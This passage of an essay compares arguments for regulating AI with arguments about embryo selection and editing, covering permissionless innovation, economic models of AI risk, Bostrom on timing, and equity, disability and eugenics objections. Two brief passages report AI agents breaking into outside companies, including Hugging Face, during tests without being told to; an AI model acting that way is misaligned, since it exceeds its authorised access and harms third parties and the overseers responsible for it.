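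The law professors Suter and Cahn (2022), in *Regulating Technology as We Rewrite Nature*, doubt that there is a right to edit embryos for any purpose. *Skinner* may protect people only from having the state operate on their bodies, which would not cover editing an embryo in a dish. The later cases on contraception and abortion concerned a right not to have children. The Court has also looked to the nation's history and traditions when deciding whether to recognize new rights. IVF at least imitates what happens in the body, but natural conception includes nothing like deliberate editing.

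They expected the Court's conservative majority to be hostile to such a claim. Later in 2022, the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and held that the nation's history and traditions did not support a right to abortion. The majority said its ruling cast no doubt on precedents unrelated to abortion, but a right to edit embryos would be new. Enríquez also concedes that Congress might lawfully restrict government funding of embryo editing. That concession might cover the current American ban, which operates through the FDA's budget, though a court might distinguish refusing to pay for an activity from preventing a regulator from considering it.

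### How much regulation the arguments rule out

Defenders of parental choice disagree about when the state may interfere. Ronald Bailey, a science writer, would let regulators consider only whether a procedure is safe and effective. The British philosopher John Harris would also let the state prevent serious harm to society, but only if the harm is "real and present, not future and speculative". Gyngell and Douglas think this limits the state too much. They argue that the state could obviously stop parents from giving their child a poison that kills one in a hundred children who take it, even though the harm would be improbable. They side with Jonathan Glover and Allen Buchanan, who would allow restrictions on choices that damage the public interest.

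None of these four objects to safety testing. A law that forbids parents to select for intelligence, which they may pursue in every other way, conflicts with state neutrality and with the parity claim. Requiring clinics to test their methods is compatible with both, and makes it more likely that parents get the child they hoped for. Objections based on inequality, disability or human dignity might still justify limits on which traits parents may select, but they would have to outweigh these arguments.

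In practice, the two kinds of rule are harder to separate. Carroll (2022), a biochemist who studies gene editing, explains in *Rewriting Nature*, a commentary on Enríquez's book, that current tools also make unintended changes to DNA, and that nobody knows how these would affect a child's development. Carroll would therefore restrict the first clinical uses to serious single-gene diseases. A regulator who weighs risks against benefits would reach much the same result, because a risk worth taking to prevent Huntington's disease is not worth taking for a few points of IQ. Defenders of free enhancement can accept this as long as the regulator would approve the edit for IQ once the risk was low enough.

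## The case for restricting neither technology

Defenders of parental choice want the state to identify a real harm before it forbids anything. Some people apply that standard to every technology and would therefore restrict neither AI nor genetic enhancement. They disagree about how much regulation that standard allows, and most of them have written far more about AI than about genes.

### Permissionless innovation

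The American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the term "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book of that name. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies without asking for approval, unless somebody can make a compelling case that a particular invention would do serious harm. If problems appear later, courts and legislators can deal with them. The opposite rule, which he calls precautionary, requires inventors to show that something is safe before anyone may use it.

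Thierer often cites the example of the internet, where the American government in the 1990s let anyone open a website or an online shop without a licence. A licensing board would have had to judge ideas before anyone had tried them, and an encyclopedia that any stranger can edit would probably have looked hopeless. People also seldom know about benefits they never received, so regulators hear much more about products that hurt someone than about products that never reached the market.

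Under this default, a clinic could offer embryo editing until somebody made a compelling case against it. That is a looser standard than the safety testing most defenders of parental choice accept.

Thierer makes an exception to his general rule for harms that are likely, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would do that kind of harm, so they could accept the rule and still want a ban. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely the catastrophe is.

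### Techno-optimism

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls technology the only lasting source of economic growth, and treats progress as a single thing that people can speed up or slow down. He says slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls such deaths "a form of murder". In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argues that AI is code that people write, own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also warns that large AI companies may welcome regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals.

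Andreessen's firm invests in AI, but his point about lives still deserves an answer. He doesn't weigh the deaths from a delay against the lives that AI might put at risk, because he thinks that danger is imaginary. His comparison of AI to a toaster is a poor reason for thinking so, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not alive, and nobody had told them to attack that company.

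### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more cautiously for a similar conclusion about AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws, largely because they expect its effects to take decades to spread.

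"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, and getting people to use the product well. The last step is usually slow. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

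Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the factors it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness. Hospitals that have had such an experience are unlikely to hand over decisions to AI quickly.

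Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limits on developing AI, but they say governments "can and must" regulate it wherever people begin to use it for highly consequential decisions. The same approach to genetics would leave researchers free to edit embryos in a dish but would regulate clinics that implant edited embryos.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

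- It restricts people because of a harm that somebody predicts, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law, for example through an emergency order.

The more of these signs an intervention shows, the better the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that a restriction on AI would last. AI has no bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium that a nuclear bomb needs, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. To make a restriction last longer, a government would have to license new models and restrict downloadable ones, and might end up controlling where researchers can move.

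Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, computers stayed legal, and companies improved their browsers, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report new ones. Against engineered diseases, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. They also note that the American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. The courts and the executive later undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

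This is a good argument about misuse, where a criminal needs more than the AI, but it is less convincing about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but they wrote before the summer of 2026, when several developers' agents broke into outside companies during tests. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. A reader who thinks superintelligence is possible cannot rely on resilience alone, because humanity could not recover from extinction.

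### The Collingridge dilemma

The dilemma Sandberg mentions comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will cause. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge illustrated the first half of the dilemma with an early royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Leaded petrol illustrates the second half. Companies began selling it in 1923, and doctors soon warned that it was poisonous. But engines, refineries and profits came to depend on it, and the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

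The dilemma is a basic objection to differential technological development. A government that wants to change the order in which technologies arrive has to act before they do, which is when it knows least about them. This is as much a problem for speeding technologies up as for slowing them down. If a government subsidised genetic enhancement in the hope of making AI safer, it would be guessing what today's embryos will choose to do in thirty years. Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies included superintelligence, which shows how wrong such guesses can look later. Someone who fully accepted the objection would neither slow AI nor subsidise enhancement.

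But the second half of the dilemma counts against permissionless innovation. Thierer wants to fix problems after they appear, which works only if people can still fix them by then. If hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI agents, a government that discovers a serious danger ten years from now may be unable to switch them off.

Collingridge recommended that governments choose technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily, rather than simply wait. Embryo selection does fairly well by that standard, since a clinic can immediately stop offering a misleading test. Embryo editing does worse, because the child keeps the edit and may pass it on. Superintelligence does worst if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people would get no second attempt.

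### How much risk faster growth is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Jones (2023), asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, each year the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance of human extinction.

He weighs the benefit of running AI for one more year against the risk. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a year. Economists who study what people will pay to avoid small risks of death value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. A 1% chance of losing a year of life therefore costs about 6% of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10%, so people should run it.

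As people grow richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop accepting the risk when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth.

When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Suppose first that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility. Consumption then has to rise about 55-fold before people should stop, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about one in three.

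Economists often assume that the appeal of money fades faster, which they express as a higher "risk aversion" number. If that number is 2 instead of 1, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are only 57% richer.

| How fast extra money loses its appeal | Extinction risk of 1% a year | Extinction risk of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (risk aversion of 1) | Run the AI for 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction | Do not start |
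| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | Run it for 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction | Do not start |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | Run it for 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction | Do not start |

At a risk of 2% a year, the first year's expected loss is 12%, which exceeds its 10% gain. A difference of one percentage point in the risk can therefore change the result from 40 years of AI to none. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures.

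In a second version of the model, people face the risk of extinction only once, when they adopt the AI. With a risk aversion of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite wealth would justify only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much good money can do a person. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose their value as money does, because they are the same kind of good as the life people are risking. The best argument against delay is therefore medical, and Andreessen is right to talk about lives rather than profits.

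Future generations make less difference here than one might expect. Jones describes a world in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. Someone who cared only about the total years people live would accept a 50% chance of extinction to get that AI. But that calculation compares AI now with no AI ever. If people could have the same AI safely in 20 years, later generations would lose almost nothing by waiting. Jones leaves such safety improvements out of his calculations, and says it may be best to delay until research has stopped lowering the risk.

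His model also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, since humanity could recover from losing 10% of its population but not from extinction.

### Learning before adoption or through it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a different reason to wait: to find out whether a technology is harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to cause a disaster, such as AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production in many sectors. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

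They work through an example with these assumptions:

1. There is a 20% chance that the technology is the disastrous kind.
2. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive.
3. Each sector that is using the technology when the disaster strikes has a 50% chance of being stuck with it.
4. The damage in such a sector is between one and five times its output.

Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Society should therefore start with the sectors where the least can go wrong and add the others as it becomes more confident. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

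Acemoglu and Lensman argue, counterintuitively, that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-improving technology does more harm if it goes wrong. A short delay also matters less when the eventual benefits are large. Unregulated companies would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to temporarily ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm, a rule on use that Narayanan and Kapoor might well accept.

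The case for delay depends on people learning about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use, so waiting would teach people nothing about them.

Suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each. Using it in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.2. But after using it everywhere, people know whether it is harmful. If they can withdraw it, they will use it in the second period only if it is safe, which adds 0.6 × 1. The total is 0.4, so they should adopt it even though they expect to lose at first. If they cannot withdraw it, they face −0.2 in both periods and should not start. (These numbers are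 only an illustration.)

Gans is probably closer to the truth about ordinary harms. Epic's sepsis tool passed its tests and failed in hospitals, and a longer wait before release would not necessarily have revealed why. He also says he is thinking of harms that have precedents, such as job losses and misinformation, so his argument cannot justify finding out through use whether AI could cause extinction.

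Doctors cannot fully learn how editing an embryo affects a person until that person has grown up, and by then they may be unable to undo the edit. That favours a small, closely monitored start over either a permanent ban or an open market, since a mistake would then harm few children.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He supposes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everybody's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If the choice is between launching it now and never launching it, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

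(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

A more realistic choice is how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose that launching it today would carry a 50% risk, and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. By Bostrom's formula, people should wait a little over nine years, until the risk is about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by just under two percentage points. The delay would roughly cancel out that gain, because about 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes during the year, and most of them would have survived the launch.

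If research removed only 1% of the risk each year, the best choice under the formula at a 50% risk would be to launch immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and research reduces it at a moderate pace.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once engineers have the finished system to study, so he would develop AI quickly until then and perhaps pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that an earlier pause could push work into less careful countries or secret military programmes, or let better computer chips pile up and make progress dangerously sudden when the pause ended.

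Bostrom's conclusion depends mainly on two assumptions: that superintelligence would extend life enormously, and that only people alive now count. He notes that he showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could be best for someone who cares about all future generations, if it made extinction less likely. A medical advance that slowed ageing without superintelligence would also greatly reduce the harm of waiting. That gives people who want AI restricted a reason to leave biotechnology free, although enhancing embryos would not help people who are already growing old.

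In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position "abhorrent". Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Even if his arithmetic is right, it does not address Piper's objection that companies have no right to risk everybody's lives.

### The consistency charge

Many people who want governments to restrict AI complain that regulators in other fields keep good drugs from patients for years and have made nuclear power needlessly expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares champion nuclear energy but want governments to track every data centre. Andreessen, who thinks precaution over nuclear power was a catastrophic mistake, can fairly ask why officials would do better with AI.

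An official who approves a drug that kills a hundred people will face an inquiry, but if the same official delays a drug that would have saved a thousand, hardly anyone will know whom to blame. An AI regulator would have much the same incentives, because they would be blamed more for a disaster than for a cure that came late.

One reply is that mistakes about drugs are easier to correct than mistakes about AI. When a bad drug reaches the market, doctors notice the harm and the drug is withdrawn, so excessive caution may cause more deaths than it prevents. If approving one bad AI system could kill everyone, the same caution might be justified. Someone can therefore believe that regulators behave the same way in both fields and still want them to have more power over AI than over drugs.

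That reply works if regulators are too cautious, but not if they cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one. They would then delay the benefits and still let dangerous models through. A limit on the computing power used in training partly avoids this problem, because officials can enforce it without judging each model. But it would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. Bostrom thinks it might be better in theory to allow any system that meets safety standards, but doubts that anyone could write precise enough standards.

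The charge also applies to people who would restrict neither technology. Thierer relies on courts and legislators to remedy harm after it occurs, and resilience depends on agencies that plan ahead and work together. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is not good at this.

A second reply is that a narrow rule on frontier AI might burden fewer people than rules on every use. California's strictest duties, for example, apply to only a handful of very large developers. Rules on use would apply to any hospital, bank or school that relied on AI for important decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that resilience requires action from many more people and organisations than limits on AI companies do.

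Their answer is that restricting a few companies also takes something away from everyone who would have used their products. How much depends on the rule. Customers hardly notice a rule that requires a developer to test a model and report the results, but a worldwide halt lasting decades would affect almost everybody. As training became cheaper, governments would probably have to extend the halt to smaller companies and eventually perhaps to individuals.

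## The case for restricting genetic enhancement as well

Most people who would restrict genetic enhancement object to what it might do to relations between rich and poor, between parents and children, or between disabled people and everyone else. They do not claim that it could kill everyone, but governments legislate against many harms far smaller than extinction, so the scope argument does not address their objections. Some of them would also restrict AI, and others have never written about it.

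### How an advantage could compound

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, imagine that people with enhanced powers of thought and communication begin to work together in a new and extremely productive way. People without the enhancement could take part only badly, or not at all. They would be "the newly disabled", like a wheelchair user outside a courthouse with no ramp. The wheelchair user can complain of injustice even if she is well off, and on this view the unenhanced could too.

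How unfair an advantage is depends partly on the trait. Height is valuable mainly because it makes a person taller than others, and this kind of comparison explains only part of the value of intelligence. Resistance to infection helps everyone, because a person who does not catch a disease cannot pass it on. Equity is therefore a better reason to stop parents choosing height than to stop them choosing a stronger immune system.

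Genes also pass to children, so an advantage could build up in a way that private tutoring does not. Suppose that each generation of a family pays for a procedure that adds 5 IQ points, and that the whole gain is heritable. If enhanced people have children only with one another, each child inherits the parents' full advantage, *g*, and ends up with *g* + 5. If they have children with unenhanced partners, the child inherits half of it on average and ends up with *g*/2 + 5. The table shows the family's advantage over people who never use the procedure. (The 5 points are invented.)

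| Generation | Enhanced partners | Unenhanced partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 9.4 |

If each generation has children with unenhanced partners, the advantage never exceeds 10 points, and it halves in each generation after the family stops paying for enhancement. Whether enhancement creates a hereditary upper class therefore depends heavily on who has children with whom. People already tend to marry others with similar schooling, which would move the result towards the first column. If the extra points also raised incomes, enhanced families could more easily afford to enhance the next generation.

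Nobody has measured how disease rates would change if parents could edit many genetic variants at once, but *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) models it. In the model, changing ten variants would cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%, and that of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. If a tenth of the population had the diabetes edits, the national rate would fall only to about 9%, but people without the edits would be 50 times as likely to get the disease as people with them. Gyngell and Savulescu, two of the paper's four authors, generally defend parental choice, yet they warn that editing may deepen inequalities in health.

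The result is a best-case estimate because Visscher and colleagues assume that scientists have found the variants that cause disease and can change them safely, which they think may be possible in about 30 years. They also modelled disease rather than intelligence or income. People without the edits would be no sicker than before, so banning the edits would make the two groups equal only by leaving more people with diabetes. Unedited people might still be worse off if voters who no longer feared diabetes stopped wanting to pay for its treatment.

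### Buchanan's reply, tested on IVF

Nucleus charges $9,999 for its embryo test and Herasight charges $25,000 or more, and neither price includes IVF. The federal health department estimates that a single IVF cycle costs $15,000 to $20,000, so American parents would pay roughly $25,000 to $45,000 for one attempt. A couple who could conceive without help would pay all of it just to choose an embryo.

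Even a free test would serve some families better than others, because polygenic scores are based mostly on data from people of European ancestry and are less accurate for everyone else. Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz (2026) found this limitation repeatedly in their review of 54 academic papers, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane would rather spread a useful innovation than ban it. A ban might block something that later turned out to help the poor, and researchers could move to a country without a ban. They point out that literacy is an extremely valuable cognitive enhancement, and that governments responded to its unequal spread by teaching more people to read.

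They propose an international body, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, to deal with patent holders whose prices keep an important invention from spreading. It would first warn the company privately, then publicly. As a last resort, it could authorise a country to let other firms make the product for perhaps one to ten years, and it would pay the patent holder a fair price.

IVF is a discouraging precedent. The first American IVF baby was born in 1981, and Truthdig reports that IVF accounted for 2.6% of births by 2023. That figure understates access, because most couples do not need IVF. But IVF has not become cheap as mobile phones did, mainly because clinics have to pay for drugs and for many hours of work by doctors and embryologists. The institute's licences would do little about those costs, although they might lower the price of a patented editing tool.

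A subsidy would do more. Israel pays for IVF until a woman has two children, and roughly 5% of births there result from it, about twice the American share. Providing IVF and an embryo test for all 3.7 million babies born in the United States each year would cost about $110 billion, at $30,000 per baby. American public schools spend about that much per child in two years. A government could afford the subsidy if the benefit were large enough, but women would still have to go through hormone injections and egg collection.

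Timing is a harder problem for Buchanan. A family that gets its first mobile phone ten years late gets the same phone or a better one, and people who missed out on vaccines or literacy can still get them later. But a person born before embryo editing becomes affordable can never have the edit. If governments want to prevent this inequality, they have to subsidise the technology from the start instead of waiting for the price to fall.

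### Sandel, Habermas and the UNESCO declaration

Other objections would remain even if every family got enhancement free. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), the American philosopher Michael Sandel argues that parents should see a child as a gift instead of something to master. He thinks good parents need both a love that accepts the child and a love that tries to transform the child, and he fears that enhancement would crowd out the first.

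In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, Savulescu replies that he cannot see why parents should accept a shorter life for a child who could have a longer and better one. He says that some parents already push their children too hard, and that the remedy is to improve parenting. His reply is convincing for health and long life, which hardly anyone doubts are good for the child. It is less convincing when parents select for musical ability and the child hates practising.

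Sandel also worries that enhancement would weaken solidarity. People who see their talents as luck have a reason to share the rewards with those who were less lucky. If parents chose talents, people might instead blame a struggling neighbour's parents for not having paid. But children don't choose their parents, so a talent that parents bought is still luck for the child. It is uncertain whether voters would see it that way.

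The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that enhancement blurs the line between what is born and what is made. Sparrow (2019) explains in *Yesterday's child* that, for Habermas, parents who design a child treat the embryo as a system to manipulate, whereas bringing up a child is a relationship with a future equal. A daughter can argue with her father about his plans for her career, but she cannot take part in a decision he made before she existed. Habermas thinks this would make it harder for her to see herself as free and as the equal of others.

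Savulescu answers that an embryo is not yet the future person, and that altering its genes does not stop parents from later treating the child as an equal. Habermas could accept that and still say the daughter would be troubled to know she was designed. How much it should trouble her depends on what her parents chose. Agar's rule that parents should pick only traits useful in any life would at least forbid them from choosing a temperament to suit the family business.

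The United Nations agency UNESCO raised a similar concern in its 1997 Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, which states that "dignity makes it imperative not to reduce individuals to their genetic characteristics". In 2015, its International Bioethics Committee said that enhancement would "jeopardize the inherent and therefore equal dignity of all human beings". Neither text is legally binding.

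Gurcan (2024), in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era*, objects that this idea of dignity depends on a disputed view of what a human being ought to be. Some people find meaning in accepting the body's limits and others in overcoming them, so a state that serves both should not enforce either view. Gurcan would keep dignity only in the sense that every human has equal moral worth, and would forbid genetic choices only on narrower grounds. Parents could not choose a trait that causes pain or shortens life, act on a belief that some group is inferior, or refuse to love a child who turned out differently. An enhancement that harmed others would be acceptable only if society dealt with the harm.

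That is a good answer to the committee's claim that enhancement necessarily violates dignity. The declaration's warning against reducing people to their genes arguably supports Gurcan, since anyone who thinks an edited child has lost her dignity is judging her by her genome. But Gurcan leaves heritable editing aside and defends only embryo selection and gene changes that descendants do not inherit.

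### The disability critique

The bioethicist Calum MacKellar thinks choosing between possible children reveals a belief that some lives are worth less than others. When parents reject an embryo because the child would be deaf, he says, they imply that living deaf people should not have existed. He would therefore prohibit selection by trait and have the state support parents well enough that they do not regard a disabled child as a burden.

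John Harris replies that he would rather not lose a hand, but that losing one would not make him less valuable as a person. In the same way, parents can prefer a hearing child without thinking less of deaf people. That seems right about what the parents believe, but a deaf person may still feel insulted when a clinic lists deafness among the conditions it screens out.

The two also disagree about whether a disability is bad in itself. Harris thinks being unable to hear harms a person in any society. But in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so many people on Martha's Vineyard, an island in Massachusetts, inherited deafness that their hearing neighbours used sign language too. According to Gurcan, deaf islanders took a full part in social and economic life. Gurcan would let parents choose either a deaf or a hearing embryo, whereas Agar would forbid anyone to make a child deaf.

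Martha's Vineyard shows that society causes much of what makes deafness hard, but some disabilities also cause hardship that social change wouldn't remove. For example, no change in neighbours' habits would prevent the dementia of Huntington's disease.

The disability critique also includes a practical concern that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. If parents who can afford genetic tests use them to avoid a condition, fewer children will have it, and those who do will more often come from poorer families. Their parents may then find it harder to win funding for schools and research. A government could guarantee this funding by law, which would help disabled people more than a ban on predicting IQ.

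### Sparrow's argument from obsolescence

Sparrow begins from something that defenders of enhancement tend to take for granted. Nobody can yet enhance a child by editing, so the debate is urgent only if the technology will improve quickly. He accepts that assumption for the sake of argument and follows it through:

1. If progress is rapid, children conceived in 2035 will get much better edits than children conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 will get better ones still.
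2. Editing has to happen in the embryo, so nobody can update the edits later.
3. Every edited child will therefore fall behind younger people, perhaps while still at school.
4. Once even a few parents edit their children, unenhanced people become obsolete as well.

Some of the consequences would be economic. Employers would prefer each new cohort for a few years, until the next one arrived, so most people's pay and status would decline throughout their lives. Parents who had paid for the best available genes would soon see better ones for sale. In an earlier paper, *Enhancement and obsolescence*, Sparrow called the result an "enhanced rat race" and argued that it might be rational to prefer that some enhancements did not exist.

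He thinks the deepest harm would be to how people understand themselves. Old people today are not outdated versions of the young, because everyone ages in the same way. But if each generation were an improvement on the last, people would resemble manufactured goods, which somebody designs for a purpose and then replaces. This makes Habermas's worry about products more specific.

Savulescu tests the argument with an example in which editing lets one generation live to 160 and the next to 320. If the government banned the first edit because its recipients would soon be obsolete, he says he would be "furious" to have lost 80 good years just because others might gain 240. He attributes much of the distress Sparrow predicts to envy, which people can learn to control. He also suggests a rule against freezing embryos for long periods, so that nobody could complain that their parents should have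 kept them frozen until a better edit was available.

This appeal to envy is a better reply about lifespan than about intelligence, because envy does not explain why an employer would prefer a more capable applicant. A person who lives to 160 still has those years when others live to 320, but an engineer may lose her job to a cleverer one. *Embracing Human Obsolescence* correctly points out that any rapid technical change poses this threat, not just enhancement, but workers can learn new skills in response to other changes, while they have no way to replace their genes.

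The assumption of rapid progress is the weakest part of the argument. *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* disputes it, according to Savulescu, and Sparrow himself says that scientists would need a long time to find out whether an edit had worked. Nobody could test in 2035 whether edits made in 2030 had produced more intelligent adults. Larger genetic studies might improve the predictions sooner, but parents would have to rely on those predictions before anyone could confirm them. Sparrow concedes that if progress is slow, falling behind the young would be much like the ageing and changing skills that people already live with.

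People who want to use genetic enhancement to counter the risk from AI cannot rely on that concession so easily, because they need large gains soon, and faster gains strengthen Sparrow's argument.

### The record of coercive eugenics

In 1907, Indiana passed the first American law for sterilising people whom officials considered unfit. More than 30 states eventually had such laws, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under them. Virginia tested its law on Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution who had become pregnant after a rape. Officials classed her, her mother and her baby as mentally deficient, though the baby later made her school's honour roll. The Supreme Court approved Buck's sterilisation by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927).

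Nazi Germany passed its own sterilisation law in 1933 and sterilised about 400,000 people. It then murdered more than 200,000 disabled people, many of them hospital patients. Democracies also practised eugenics, some of them for decades after the Nazi regime fell. Sweden kept its sterilisation laws until the 1970s. Japan sterilised about 25,000 people under a law that lasted from 1948 to 1996, which its Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional only in 2024.

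Defenders of enhancement rely here on Agar's distinction between state coercion and parental choice. A couple who decline an embryo test keep the ability to have children, which Carrie Buck lost when Virginia sterilized her.

The old eugenics was coercive, but its supporters also ranked human beings by worth, relied on bad science, and mistook the effects of poverty for heredity. Parents who choose freely can make all the same mistakes. UNESCO's committee, quoted by Gurcan, fears that many separate decisions could add up to "a kind of eugenics in the search for a 'perfect child'".

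Market pressure weakens the defence further, because a choice can be legally free but not well informed. Suppose a disease affects one person in 200, and selecting an embryo halves the risk. A company can advertise this as a 50% reduction or as a fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. Cohn and colleagues found warnings in several papers that companies prefer the larger number. Regulators could require both figures, which would make the choice freer without forbidding anything.

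Pressure from insurers and courts would be more serious. American law stops health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, but the ban does not cover life or disability insurers. Savulescu writes that it "may be negligent" not to enhance one's child. If courts agreed, parents who refused could face lawsuits, and the state would again be penalising people for having the wrong children. Anyone who defends enhancement as a matter of choice should therefore want a legal right to refuse it.

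### Torres's charge against the AI-risk movement

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement, argues in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that Yudkowsky and Soares care less about the human species than their book suggests. Torres says they would count technologically modified "posthumans" as part of humanity, so they would not regard being replaced by them as extinction. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that being replaced by a better organism does not worry him, but "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." Torres calls this outlook "digital eugenics" and considers it more extreme than the old kind because it would replace humans instead of trying to improve them.

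Torres agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, and wants a permanent ban on building one. Yudkowsky and Soares want to build it once somebody knows how to do so safely. Their research organisation has said that never building such systems would be "tragic".

Most of this concerns a distant future of digital minds and has little to do with a couple choosing between two embryos, but one of Yudkowsky's remarks is more relevant. He questions whether it would be ethical to have an ordinary child if parents could have a "transhuman" one, and compares it to deliberately having a severely disabled child. He does not propose forcing anyone, and says he sees the case for letting living people refuse brain upgrades. But in making the comparison he ranks possible children by how capable they are, which is what MacKellar objects to. The comparison also conflicts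 with the claim in *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* that society should not decide which traits are good.

Torres does not show that parental choice is coercive, and an idea can be sound even if some of its supporters hold alarming views. But the AI-risk case for enhancement does resemble the old eugenics in one respect, because it justifies having more intelligent children partly by what they would do for everyone else. In Agar's account, parents choose for the sake of the child or the family. If a government paid for enhancement to produce people who could solve alignment, it would be shaping the population for a public purpose. That would still be very different from sterilising anyone, but the government would no longer be neutral about which children parents have.

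### The moratorium call and Smith's comparison with AI

In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing, giving safety as their main reason. Their members develop treatments for existing patients, so they know the tools well. They also have an interest in preventing a scandal over edited babies, which might damage their field.

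The moratorium would cover editing to prevent disease as well as editing to enhance, and would not restrict embryo selection, so it is not a rejection of enhancement itself. Someone who wants parents to be free to enhance their children could support it if it ended once the methods were safe. People who accept Habermas's argument would want a ban that lasted no matter how safe the methods became.

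Wesley Smith, a conservative writer at the Discovery Institute, wants to stop heritable editing altogether. In National Review's *Do We Have the Will (or Desire) to Prevent Biotechnological Anarchy?*, he predicts that designer babies will become more profitable than preventing disease. He accepts gene therapy that makes changes patients cannot pass on, such as the approved treatment for sickle cell disease.

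Smith distrusts the promises scientists make. He says they agreed not to grow embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days when they could not yet do so, then abandoned the limit once they could. He overstates this, since 14 days is still the legal limit in Britain. But he is right that researchers give up little by accepting a rule before they can do what it forbids.

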